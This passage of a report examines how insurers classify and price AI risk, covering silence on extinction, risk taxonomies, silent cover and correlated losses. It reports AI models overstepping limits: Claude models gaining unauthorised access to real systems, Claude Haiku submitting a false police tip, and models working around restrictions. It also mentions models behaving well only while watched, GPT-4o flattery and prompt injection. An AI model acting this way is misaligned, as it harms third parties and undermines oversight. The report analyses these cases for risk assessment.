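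Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, so the criticism is credible. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed the same pattern, accepting that the risk from one model was very low but finding several steps of the argument weak.

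For an insurer, the reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. Good training may keep the next model safe too, but a model that is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much damage becomes less safe with each improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

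A one-year policy signed that month would also cover the use of models that did not yet exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on the tests. Outsiders often can't see the underlying evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that redactions in a METR report on the company's research made METR's work hard for others to verify.

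### What does insurers' silence prove?

Developers' staff talk openly about extinction and insurers hardly mention it. A reader might conclude that the people who assess risk for a living have looked at the danger and found it negligible. An argument against that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Insurance pays survivors, using assets that have survived.
2. Extinction leaves no survivors and no usable assets.
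3. So insurers have no commercial reason to estimate the chance of extinction.
4. So their silence is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

Insurance does depend on survivors. A life policy pays the family of the person who died, and the insurer raises the money from bonds and shares that have value only because other people are still working and trading. The point even applies to disasters much smaller than extinction, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns:

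insurer's loss = the smaller of its claims and its assets

The owners of an insurer with $20 billion lose their whole investment whether an event causes $20 billion in claims or $2 trillion. They therefore have no commercial reason to distinguish between a disaster that just bankrupts the insurer and a much larger one, even one that causes human extinction.

Unlike extinction, loss of control may leave billions of survivors. In the World Economic Forum's gradual version of it, people, companies and courts still exist. A catastrophe that just met the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold would kill more than 800 million people and leave over seven billion alive, many of them with life insurance claims. Insurers already estimate losses from lethal pandemics, and they could do the same for one that began with AI. The argument therefore justifies silence only about extinction. Silence about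 lesser catastrophes needs other explanations, such as exclusions and the lack of data.

Insurers have a commercial reason to estimate the chance of extinction, but not one that a sensible insurer would act on. Suppose an insurer sells a pension that starts in 30 years, and believes there is a 1% chance of extinction every year. It would expect to owe the pension in only 74% of cases (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), so it could charge about a quarter less than its rivals. If it were wrong, it would run out of money to pay its pensioners, and a supervisor would be unlikely to let it take that gamble. Governments have a much better reason to estimate the chance of extinction, since they can try to prevent it, and RAND's assessment exists because of an act of Congress.

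If insurers accepted Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over a decade, they could not justify leaving extinction out of their stress tests just because it is rare. His estimate works out to about 1% a year, twice the 0.5% that Swiss Re uses for its stress tests. But insurers use stress tests to work out how much capital they need to survive an event, and no amount of capital would let them survive extinction.

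Silence is evidence against a danger only if insurers would be more likely to speak up when the danger is real. Imagine someone who starts with a 10% estimate that the danger is serious. She thinks insurers would stay silent 95% of the time if it were negligible, and 85% of the time if it were serious. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, their silence changes her estimate to:

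(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9%

Those inputs are invented, but any two similar percentages give a small change, so the argument holds for extinction. It doesn't support Hubinger's figure, because insurers would say almost as little if the chance were one in a million. WTW's position is consistent with either figure, since Galy and colleagues say the probability is useless to a board, not that it is low.

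### Can small failures warn of large ones?

An insurer could reply that it doesn't need to estimate extinction, because it can observe and insure smaller failures that already happen and have the same causes. WTW's failure modes rely on this idea. The reply has practical merit, because an insurer that covers a runaway AI purchasing agent can require spending limits, activity logs and an off switch. The habit of building in such controls might also help with more dangerous systems. Some proposals would use insurance for AI developers in a similar way.

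Using small failures to estimate the chance of large ones is harder. Seismologists can do this for earthquakes, because earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each additional point of magnitude. A region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more should have about ten of magnitude 7 or more. Nobody has found a rule of this kind for AI. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), WTW's research network found that AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Far more people were using AI by 2024, so the rise doesn't show that each use had become more dangerous, and it doesn't measure how likely or how severe the worst case is.

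An insurer would also have to know what caused each failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. The cases are ordinary accidents if the set-up error was the whole cause, but small examples of loss of control if a better-aligned model would have stopped. According to a critic cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the set-up error was the best explanation, and later walked the letter back.

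Small failures can also go unnoticed. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Few companies that buy insurance could search that many records.

The reply fails completely if the most dangerous systems produce no small failures first. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A system that behaved well only while people could correct it would give its insurer years of clean records. Forecasters disagree about how likely such a surprise is. Some of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a lower probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity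 partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

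## What new categories of AI risk have they proposed?

An insurer can learn from small AI failures only if it records them in consistent categories. Since 2025, insurers, brokers and researchers have proposed several sets of categories. Some describe what can go wrong for a company, while others connect each failure to a legal claim or an insurance policy, so the same incident can have a different name, responsible party and insurer depending on the set used.

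### Seven risk types from the Geneva Association

In their October 2025 report for the Geneva Association, Jia and colleagues divide the AI risks that businesses face into seven types. For each type they compare older AI with generative AI, to show what the newer technology adds:

| Type | With older AI | What generative AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A wrong forecast disrupts stock management | False or irrelevant answers; work lost when the service fails partway through a task |
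| Cybersecurity and privacy | Criminals use AI to plan attacks; companies mishandle data | Attackers take over a model by hiding instructions in text |
| Reputational and market | Misuse of AI damages customers' trust | Poor automated messages; deeper dependence on AI |
| Workforce | Automation replaces some staff | AI agents could replace many more; staff must learn to check AI's work |
| Regulatory and compliance | New laws; unclear accountability | Copyright claims |
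| Bias and ethics | Biased decisions | New content that repeats and spreads stereotypes |
| Environmental, social and governance | Heavy use of electricity and water | Much greater need for computing power |

Jia and colleagues think many of these risks are stronger versions of older ones. The new risks come mainly from AI's ability to create content, and include hallucinations (false statements presented with confidence) and unauthorised copies of protected work. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that generative AI can reduce risk, for example by improving software or detecting attacks, but they don't estimate the net effect.

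According to Jia and colleagues, the first four types in the table mainly cause losses to the company itself, while the other three can also lead to claims from outsiders. It is hard to accept that cyber risk belongs in the first group, because customers often sue when a company leaks their records.

The seven types do not include loss of control. An appendix to the report reprints a 2019 classification by Martin Eling, a contributing author, which had a category called "control risks" for rogue AI and superintelligence that escapes human oversight. The 2025 report comes closest to this in a separate box on AI agents, where Christoph Krieg of the insurance technology company Peak3 warns that it may be difficult to trace the cause of an agent's harmful action or decide who is liable. The "control risks" category disappeared during six years in which AI became far more capable, partly because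 Jia and colleagues consider only commercial risks and leave harm to society for other research.

Jia and colleagues apply Berliner's conditions of insurability and doubt that losses are random, because companies rarely have a systematic way to validate a model's output. The worst-case loss could be very large if faulty AI-written code disrupted many services. They expect the shortage of loss data to ease in the medium term. A more lasting problem is that the buyer knows more than the insurer. A company can modify a model after the insurer has assessed it, and may become careless once it is insured. Insurers could require audits, outside certification and reports of changes to the model.

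The report doesn't apply the conditions to each of the seven types, which hides large differences between them. The electricity bill for a data centre and the cost of retraining staff are fairly predictable, so they fail the randomness condition for reasons unrelated to how AI behaves. A copyright claim over a single advertisement is a moderate loss of a kind that insurers have covered for decades.

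### What 600 businesses said they wanted

To measure demand, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people in February 2025 who influenced their organisation's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All worked for organisations that used generative AI and had recently bought or renewed insurance.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks | Over 90% |
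| Would pay at least 10% more for it | Over two thirds |
| Wanted cover for AI-related cyber risks | Over 50% |
| Thought a separate AI policy should cover the risks | Over 40% |
| Had experienced or heard of inaccurate or misleading output at their organisation | 34.7% |
| Believed their current insurance covered AI risks (organisations with more than 50 employees) | Over 60% |

Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution, since respondents didn't have to spend any money. A rough check supports their caution. If two thirds of business customers paid 10% more, total premiums would rise by almost 7%. The consultancy Deloitte forecasts that AI insurance could be worth $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032. A 7% rise would equal that only if the entire business insurance market were about $70 billion a year, and it is many times larger.

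Demand also varied with business size. Fewer than 40% of the smallest businesses would pay at least 10% more, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large ones. In the United States, 68% of respondents found generative AI very useful in their daily work, compared with 18% in Japan. Tomo Asaka describes current demand for this insurance in Japan as limited.

Organisations that had suffered severe AI failures were especially interested in cover. Insurers that base their price on the average user would charge too little if the riskiest users are the ones who buy.

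Perhaps the most important finding of the survey is that most of the larger organisations believed they already had cover. Nobody compared the respondents' answers with their policies, and some of those policies may have contained no reference to AI.

### A warranty that nobody meant to offer

Lockton's *Ready or Not* describes a loss that could fall into a gap between existing insurance policies. Lockton Re, the broker's reinsurance business, published it in February 2026 with Armilla AI, an AI insurance specialist. In Lockton Re's (2026) summary of the scenario, a company's customer service chatbot promises warranties that the company does not offer. Nobody has broken into the system or intended any harm, but the company faces a financial loss and possible trouble with regulators.

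Suppose a company's chatbot tells 3,000 buyers of washing machines that their two-year warranty lasts five years. If one machine in ten breaks down in the extra three years and each repair costs $200, keeping the promise will cost the company $60,000. Its cyber policy may not pay because there was no security breach. General liability insurance normally requires an injury or damaged property, and the buyers have suffered neither. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in a service, but many policies exclude guarantees a company gives its customers.

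In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The ruling left open which insurance policy, if any, should cover such a mistake.

Lockton Re and Armilla suggest that insurers treat AI as its own risk category. They argue that AI differs fundamentally from traditional software because its outputs are probabilistic. A chatbot may answer correctly many times and then give a wrong answer, even though nothing has broken. In Carrier Management (2026), Baiju Devani of Armilla says underwriters need to consider the "novel perils" that AI creates.

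Armilla would gain from this change. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) describes it as the only firm of its kind that deals exclusively in AI insurance, with backing from Swiss Re and other insurers. The gap in the warranty example could still be real, but an insurer could close it by adding a sentence to a professional liability policy, without creating a new category.

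### What exactly is silent AI?

*Silent AI* means AI losses that an insurer may have to pay under a policy whose wording neither includes nor excludes them. For example, if an AI controller overheats a furnace and burns down a factory, a fire policy that doesn't mention AI will probably pay, because it covers fire. The insurer may never have considered this danger when it priced the policy.

In the warranty case, the company's policies may not mention AI, but their ordinary terms could still exclude the claim. That would be a gap in cover, whereas silent AI is closer to cover that the insurer didn't mean to give. When a policy doesn't mention AI, the policyholder may still have to go to court to learn whether the insurer must pay. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, which gives insurers a reason to make the wording clear.

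"Silent cyber" was the earlier problem of cyber losses under policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. If a hacker overheated a furnace and started a fire, for example, it could be unclear whether the fire policy covered the damage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to the 2017 NotPetya attack. Lloyd's later told insurers to state clearly, starting in 2020, whether property policies covered or excluded cyber losses. WTW expects a similar pattern for AI. According to Risk & Insurance, WTW notes that the ambiguity over cyber narrowed quickly once claims and lawsuits arrived.

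The comparison has limits, because a cyber loss usually involves an identifiable event, such as an intrusion. As Leung and colleagues point out, AI can play several different roles in a loss:

- It can be the cause, as with the furnace.
- It can be a tool. In 2024 fraudsters used a fake video of a finance chief to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.
- It can be the product that failed, such as faulty diagnostic software.
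- It can be part of the background, as when an architect uses AI to draft a few emails about a building that later collapses.

This makes AI exclusions harder to write than cyber exclusions. A clause that excludes every loss "arising out of" AI could lead to a dispute over the architect's emails, while a narrow clause could leave much of the silent cover in place. Insurance Business' *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns* describes a split between insurers that still rely on traditional wording and those that offer explicit AI cover with stricter conditions.

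### Comparing 55 threats with 26 insurance products

In a study first published in May 2026 and revised in June, Leung and colleagues tried to map where AI cover is explicit, silent or excluded. They took 55 threats from security catalogues and other sources, and selected 26 insurance items: 14 products that offer AI cover, six ordinary types of policy (such as cyber and directors' liability), and six actual or expected exclusions.

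Three people independently used public documents to code each of the 1,430 combinations, with AI models helping to find and check evidence. They discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious code when they couldn't agree.

| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: public material indicates cover | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent: cover is uncertain | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
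| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

They found that insurers specialise. Munich Re concentrates on model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from those in the training data. Armilla and some Lloyd's insurers emphasise hallucination, and the cyber insurer Coalition has a product for deepfakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy has an affirmative code for 44 of the 55 threats, while Munich Re's aiSure has one for 12. No product clearly covers "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval.

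The study's main weakness is that it measures how products are marketed. If a product page mentioned hallucination, the coders marked hallucination as covered, even though the contract could contain conditions that let the insurer reject a claim. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of affirmative codes as an upper limit.

The percentages also don't show how much insurance is in force. More than half of the 26 items are in the study because they offer AI cover, so a high share of affirmative codes partly reflects how the items were selected. A policy that 50 start-ups buy counts as much as an exclusion that applies to a million businesses. The coders counted one standard exclusion, which any American insurer using the industry's common forms can adopt, as excluding only three threats because they stayed close to its published wording. Leung and colleagues expect it to exclude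 more in practice.

The study contains no claims data either, but a companion paper compared its threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. The lack of recorded incidents doesn't prove that drift is harmless, because a model's slow loss of accuracy is much less likely to make the news than deepfake fraud. But the comparison does suggest that insurers aren't simply offering cover for the failures that happen most often.

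### A separate risk or an amplifier of old ones?

WTW disagrees with Lockton Re about whether AI needs its own category. Risk & Insurance reports that WTW sees AI mainly as an amplifier of risks that existing types of insurance already cover. Its scheme has four overlapping categories, which in plain terms are:

- *performance risk*: the AI system makes a mistake;
- *misuse risk*: someone uses it to do harm;
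- *governance risk*: an organisation supervises it badly;
- *systemic risk*: many organisations depend on the same model or supplier.

The scheme comes from the Willis Research Network, WTW's research programme. Risk & Insurance doesn't name individual authors. The scheme is probably from the Risk and Resilience review that Willis had announced two days earlier in *Leaders must move from caution to control as AI reshapes risk* (2026). Madhok and Lior's *AI liability in practice* (2026) had covered related questions for the same network in February.

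WTW's categories overlap because each describes a different aspect of a loss. Performance concerns what went wrong, misuse whether someone intended harm, governance why nobody prevented it, and systemic risk how many others were affected. If a supplier's faulty update makes a bank's model reject good loan applications, the bank's managers ignore the warnings, and other banks use the same model, the loss falls under performance, governance and systemic risk.

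The scheme is meant to connect failures to legal claims and the policies that might pay them. When AI injures someone or damages property, courts usually give more weight to whether people took reasonable care than to the involvement of AI. This supports WTW's view that much of the risk is familiar. Responsibility for purely financial losses is harder to assign, because the developer, the data provider, the company that installed the system and its user may blame one another.

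Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, distinguishes between *information risk* and *action risk*. A chatbot that gives bad investment advice creates information risk, because a person still decides whether to follow it, while an agent that can trade shares creates action risk. Zhu also describes a scale of autonomy. It starts with systems that only suggest text, followed by tools that need a person's approval, then agents that act alone online, and finally groups of agents and machines that act in the physical world.

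On this view, the important questions for an underwriter are what the system is allowed to do and who has to approve its actions. The answers can differ greatly between two customers with the same model. One may use it to draft emails, while the other lets it make payments.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip went into the site's records as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic notified them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website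 received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notification to 7 October, 81 days after the event.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the effects of the known cases minimal. It describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Fortune doesn't mention any restriction in the Philadelphia case, so the instructions may have contributed as much as the model's persistence.

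Nobody is known to have made an insurance claim. To compare the schemes, suppose that the tip had accused a real man, the police had searched his home, and he had sued Anthropic. All the schemes are older than the incident, so placing it in them takes some judgement:

| Scheme | Category | Cause | Responsible party | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Operational, or bias and ethics | False output | Unclear: developer, deployer or user | Professional or product liability |
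| Lockton Re and Armilla | AI as its own class | Error without a security breach | The company using the AI | A dedicated AI policy |
| WTW | Performance or governance | The model's mistake, or poor supervision of the task | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Professional or directors' liability |
| Leung and colleagues | Tool misuse or rogue agent | Too much authority, or behaviour outside its instructions | Not specified | AI liability; possibly cyber |
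| Zhu | Action risk | Power to submit a form without approval | Whoever gave the agent that power | A combination of policies |

The schemes' most useful disagreement is about what caused the tip. If the model made a mistake, Anthropic should change its training, but if the task was badly supervised, Anthropic should require a person's approval before the model sends anything to a real website. An insurer would want to know which explanation was right before renewing the policy. WTW's separate list of six failure modes is ambiguous in the same way, because the tip could be a loss of control or an accidental failure. In Allianz's 2018 report, the tip would probably have come under safety.

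Responsibility is unusually clear here because Anthropic both developed and operated the model. If a customer had run the same model through another company's software, Anthropic, the customer and the software company might all have disputed the claim. Jia and colleagues advise businesses to divide this responsibility in their contracts, but the man whose home was searched would not have been a party to those contracts.

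The category could also determine which policy pays. In the table by Leung and colleagues, seven insurance items, including standard cyber insurance, are coded affirmative for tool misuse. Only five are coded affirmative for rogue agents, and standard cyber insurance has no public position on them. A claims handler who relied on the table could therefore reach different conclusions about the same policy form, depending on the category.

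The man might do better to sue for defamation than to rely on any of these newer categories. General liability policies have traditionally covered defamation, so Anthropic's insurer might pay without deciding whether Claude was a rogue agent, unless the policy excluded AI.

### Which categories describe a new cause of loss?

One way to tell whether a proposed category is new is to imagine a human employee or ordinary software in place of the AI system. If the cause of the loss would be essentially the same, the category only renames an existing risk.

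Most of the proposed categories fail this test. Employers discriminated and publishers infringed copyright long before AI. Deepfake fraud is a cheaper and more convincing form of impersonation, and poor AI governance is poor management of a new tool. Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI washing, because companies could always lie to investors about their products. These categories can still help an insurer notice that an old risk is growing.

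Hallucination is a partly new risk. The harm is familiar, since an employee can also give a customer false information, but fault is harder to prove. Liability often depends on showing that someone was careless, and a company can choose a good model and test it thoroughly, yet still know that it will occasionally invent an answer. However, a measurable error rate could make the risk easier to price.

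Prompt injection is more plausibly a new risk. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker may not need to break into a computer or deceive a person, so insurers could refuse to pay under both a cyber policy that requires unauthorised access and a crime policy that requires a deceived employee. The danger is greatest for an agent that can read private data, receive content from strangers and send messages out. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of these three abilities before relying on insurance.

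The clearest new cause of harm is an AI agent taking an action that no person chose and no attacker caused. Ordinary software can also do damage without an attacker, but its programmers usually specify the kinds of action it can take. Employees can exceed their instructions, but the law has established rules for when their employer is liable. The Philadelphia tip is a small example of a case between these two. Zhu's "action risk" describes this cause better than "operational" or "performance" risk, which also include wrong answers that nobody acts on.

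Many companies depend on a few foundation models. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new insurability problem among the cases they place outside conventional insurance. Each company's loss could still come from an ordinary fault, such as an outage or a wrong answer, but many companies would make claims at once.

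## Why do insurers fear many AI losses at once?

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses that hit many policies at the same time from one common cause. They have long dealt with it in storms. A hurricane can damage a hundred thousand roofs in a night, but a hurricane that hits Florida does not reach Japan. An insurer can cover both places, or buy protection from a reinsurer that does, and expect very heavy losses in only one of them in a given year. A fault in a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which many companies build their own products, is not confined to one region. Risk & Insurance reports that WTW considers this the most challenging kind of AI risk for insurers, because it undermines the assumption that spreading policies widely makes an insurer safer.

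### How one flaw reaches thousands of policies

In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after users complained that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how a provider can change every product built on its model at once.

Suppose the same thing happened to a model that runs business agents. A retailer in Canada uses one to decide on refunds, a bank in Spain uses one to review loan applications, and a clinic in South Korea uses one to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. After the update, all three agents agree too readily with whoever is asking. The retailer gives money away, the bank makes bad loans and the clinic harms patients. The companies bought their software from different suppliers, but all the suppliers had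 built on the same model. An insurer that covered all three could face their losses at once, even though it thought it had spread its risk across three countries and industries.

Hill and Pocock warn that a critical flaw in one popular AI model "could trigger claims across thousands of unrelated policyholders simultaneously", as quoted in the Royal Gazette. Their paper, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, was written with MIT and the AI insurance firm Testudo and published by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in March 2026. A report described in Asia Insurance Review makes a similar argument that property insurers can control systemic risk by covering different places and industries, but functionally identical AI systems can fail together wherever they are and however carefully each owner manages them.

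The AI market is concentrated, so a fault at one company could cause many losses at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. If the three model providers had equal shares, a fault at one of them could affect about 27% of deployments.

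Companies that buy AI from different providers may still suffer losses at the same time. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, who distinguish between *concentration*, where companies share a provider, and *correlation*, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. For example, two recruitment tools from rival developers might both reject older applicants because they learned from similar hiring records. Neither tool would go offline, so an insurer might notice the pattern only after lawsuits began.

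The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it is better evidence of what one insurer worries about than of how often separate systems fail together. Cueto also cites research by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, which found that Fortune 100 companies report 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019. AI adoption is one cause of the increase, though companies may also be describing their risks more thoroughly.

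Losses can also accumulate without any technical fault. If an appeal court decides that companies are liable for whatever their AI agents promise, thousands of policies become more expensive for insurers on the same day. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

Agents that work well alone may also behave badly together. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again, creating a loop that nobody had designed. Similar loops between trading programs have caused sudden market crashes, and Trout and colleagues fear something comparable among agents that buy, sell and negotiate. They estimate that no more than 50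 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

### The arithmetic of shared losses

The danger to an insurer depends on how strongly the losses on its policies are linked. If all the policies carry the same risk and every pair is equally correlated, then:

variance of total losses = *n* × σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

In this formula, *n* is the number of policies, σ² is the variance of one policy's yearly loss, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. Variance measures how widely losses spread around their average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. If ρ is 0, knowing about a loss on one policy doesn't help predict losses on the others, and if ρ is 1, either every policy has a loss or none does.

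Suppose an insurer has *n* policies, each with loss variance σ², and the losses on any two policies have correlation ρ. The individual variances add up to *n* × σ², and the correlations add *n* × (*n* − 1) × ρ × σ² to the variance of total losses. With 10,000 policies, the first sum has 10,000 terms and the second has nearly 100 million, so even a weak correlation can add more variance than all the individual variances combined.

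Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year whatever the correlation between losses. For one policy, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($1 million)², so σ is about $99,500. If losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, and the insurer will pay between $80 million and $120 million in about 19 years out of 20. If the correlation is 0.05, the term in square brackets is about 501 and the standard deviation rises to about $223 million, more than twice the expected loss.

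In this example, even a correlation of 0.05 means that when one company has a loss, the chance that any other given company also has one rises from 1% to about 6%.

Selling more policies does little to reduce an insurer's relative risk when losses are correlated. If an insurer grows from 10,000 policies to a million and losses are independent, the standard deviation of total losses falls from 10% of expected losses to 1%. With a correlation of 0.05 between policies, the standard deviation stays above 220% of expected losses.

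### What this does to an insurer's capital

Insurers hold capital to pay claims in years when premiums aren't enough. European rules require enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, the standard Swiss Re uses for its stress tests. If losses are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss in the example is about $126 million, so the insurer needs about $26 million on top of the $100 million it expects to pay.

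With correlated losses, the standard deviation isn't enough to work out the capital, because it doesn't show how the bad years are distributed. Suppose that the correlation comes from one shared failure, which either happens in a given year or doesn't. Every row below has the same expected loss ($100 million), the same correlation (0.05) and the same standard deviation ($223 million):

| How often the shared failure happens | Total loss in that year | Total loss in other years | 1-in-200 loss |
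|---|---|---|---|
| One year in 10 | $770 million | $26 million | $810 million |
| One year in 100 | $2.3 billion | $78 million | $2.3 billion |
| One year in 1,000 | $7.1 billion | $93 million | $120 million |

If the failure happens once a century, the insurer needs about $2.2 billion of capital, roughly 85 times as much as with independent losses. If the investors who provide it want a return of 10% a year, each policy has to earn them about $22,000 on top of its $10,000 of expected claims, compared with $260 if losses were independent. So a company could pay three times as much for insurance even though its own chance of a loss hadn't changed.

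The bottom row is more worrying because a 1-in-200 test doesn't detect a failure that happens once in 1,000 years. The insurer could pass the test with about $20 million of capital and then face $7.1 billion in claims.

The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. To estimate the real figure, an insurer would have to know which models its clients use and how those models fail. Trout and colleagues put the share of AI agents that depend on the same three model providers at over 80%, but they note that nobody tracks this share systematically, so their figure is a rough guide. They also report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, meaning that it came from policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer with such policies may not know the *n* in the formula either.

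Gallagher Re doubts that the usual tests of AI models would supply the missing number. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) summarises the broker's June 2026 report on the subject. AI developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark score shows how many tasks a model got wrong, but an insurer also needs to know whether other models got the same ones wrong. For example, two models that each fail 2% of tasks get the same score whether or not they fail the same ones. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on only 0.04% of tasks, but if they make identical mistakes, both fail on 2%, which is 50 times as many.

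Benchmarks may even increase the correlation. Gallagher Re argues that models may become more alike when developers train them to do well on the same narrow tests. This is plausible, but the broker's published summary contains no measurement of the effect.

### What would a large AI loss cost?

Published estimates of the cost range from a few billion dollars to several trillion. They measure different things:

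| Event | Real or imagined | Estimated loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a cloud provider (Lloyd's, 2017) | Imagined | $53 billion on average in the extreme case | Economic losses, mostly uninsured |
| Technology outage, November 2025 | Real | $5–15 billion | Losses according to industry assessments |
| Severe AI disaster (Trout and colleagues) | Imagined | About $100 billion | Direct damage only |

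Lloyd's made its estimate with the modelling firm Cyence before the current AI boom. It is probably the source of the $50 billion figure that Allianz quoted in its 2018 report. In the scenario, attackers tamper with the software that divides a cloud provider's computers among its customers, and the customers' systems fail together. Lloyd's put the average loss in the extreme version at $53 billion, but thought it could range from $15 billion to $121 billion, depending on such things as how long the systems stayed down. Insurance would have covered less than a fifth of the loss.

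Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re cited a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider as evidence of the exposure that builds up when businesses share a few suppliers. The outage supports the argument about concentration among suppliers, but it was not a case of an AI model giving wrong answers. The same is true of the better-known outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to a cybersecurity product disabled about 8.5 million devices.

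Outages are also the easier kind of shared failure to insure. Everyone notices at once, the provider starts repairs within minutes, and a policy can specify how many hours of interruption it covers. Slightly wrong answers from a model over six months are harder to insure, because no one knows when the losses began or which decisions the errors affected. Zurich and St. Gallen similarly sort AI risks by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. In *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation*, Zurich places correlated failures and cascading effects at the frontier of insurability, where there are not yet credible loss estimates.

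The scenario that has attracted the most attention is a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. Trout and colleagues write that it could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Companies might stop using AI, investors might sell their shares in AI companies, and insurers might suddenly withdraw cover. Rosanes makes clear in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a risk scenario, not a forecast. It has no probability attached, and the figure for lost output relies on a comparison with models of cyber catastrophes.

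The main historical precedent in the same report supports a much smaller ratio of total cost to direct loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost output. That is 2.7 times the $56 billion direct loss of life and property, compared with more than 20 times in the AI scenario. They have some reasons to expect a higher ratio with AI, because the American government stepped in quickly after the 2001 attacks and the economy now depends heavily on AI investment. But if that dependence is the reason, much of the damage would come from a fall in AI investment, which could happen without a disaster and which insurers could not prevent by keeping their cover in place.

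An insurer's share would depend on how much of the direct damage it had covered. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Claims from $100 billion in damage would be within that range if insurance covered a fifth of it, or $20 billion, but far above it if insurance covered all of the damage.

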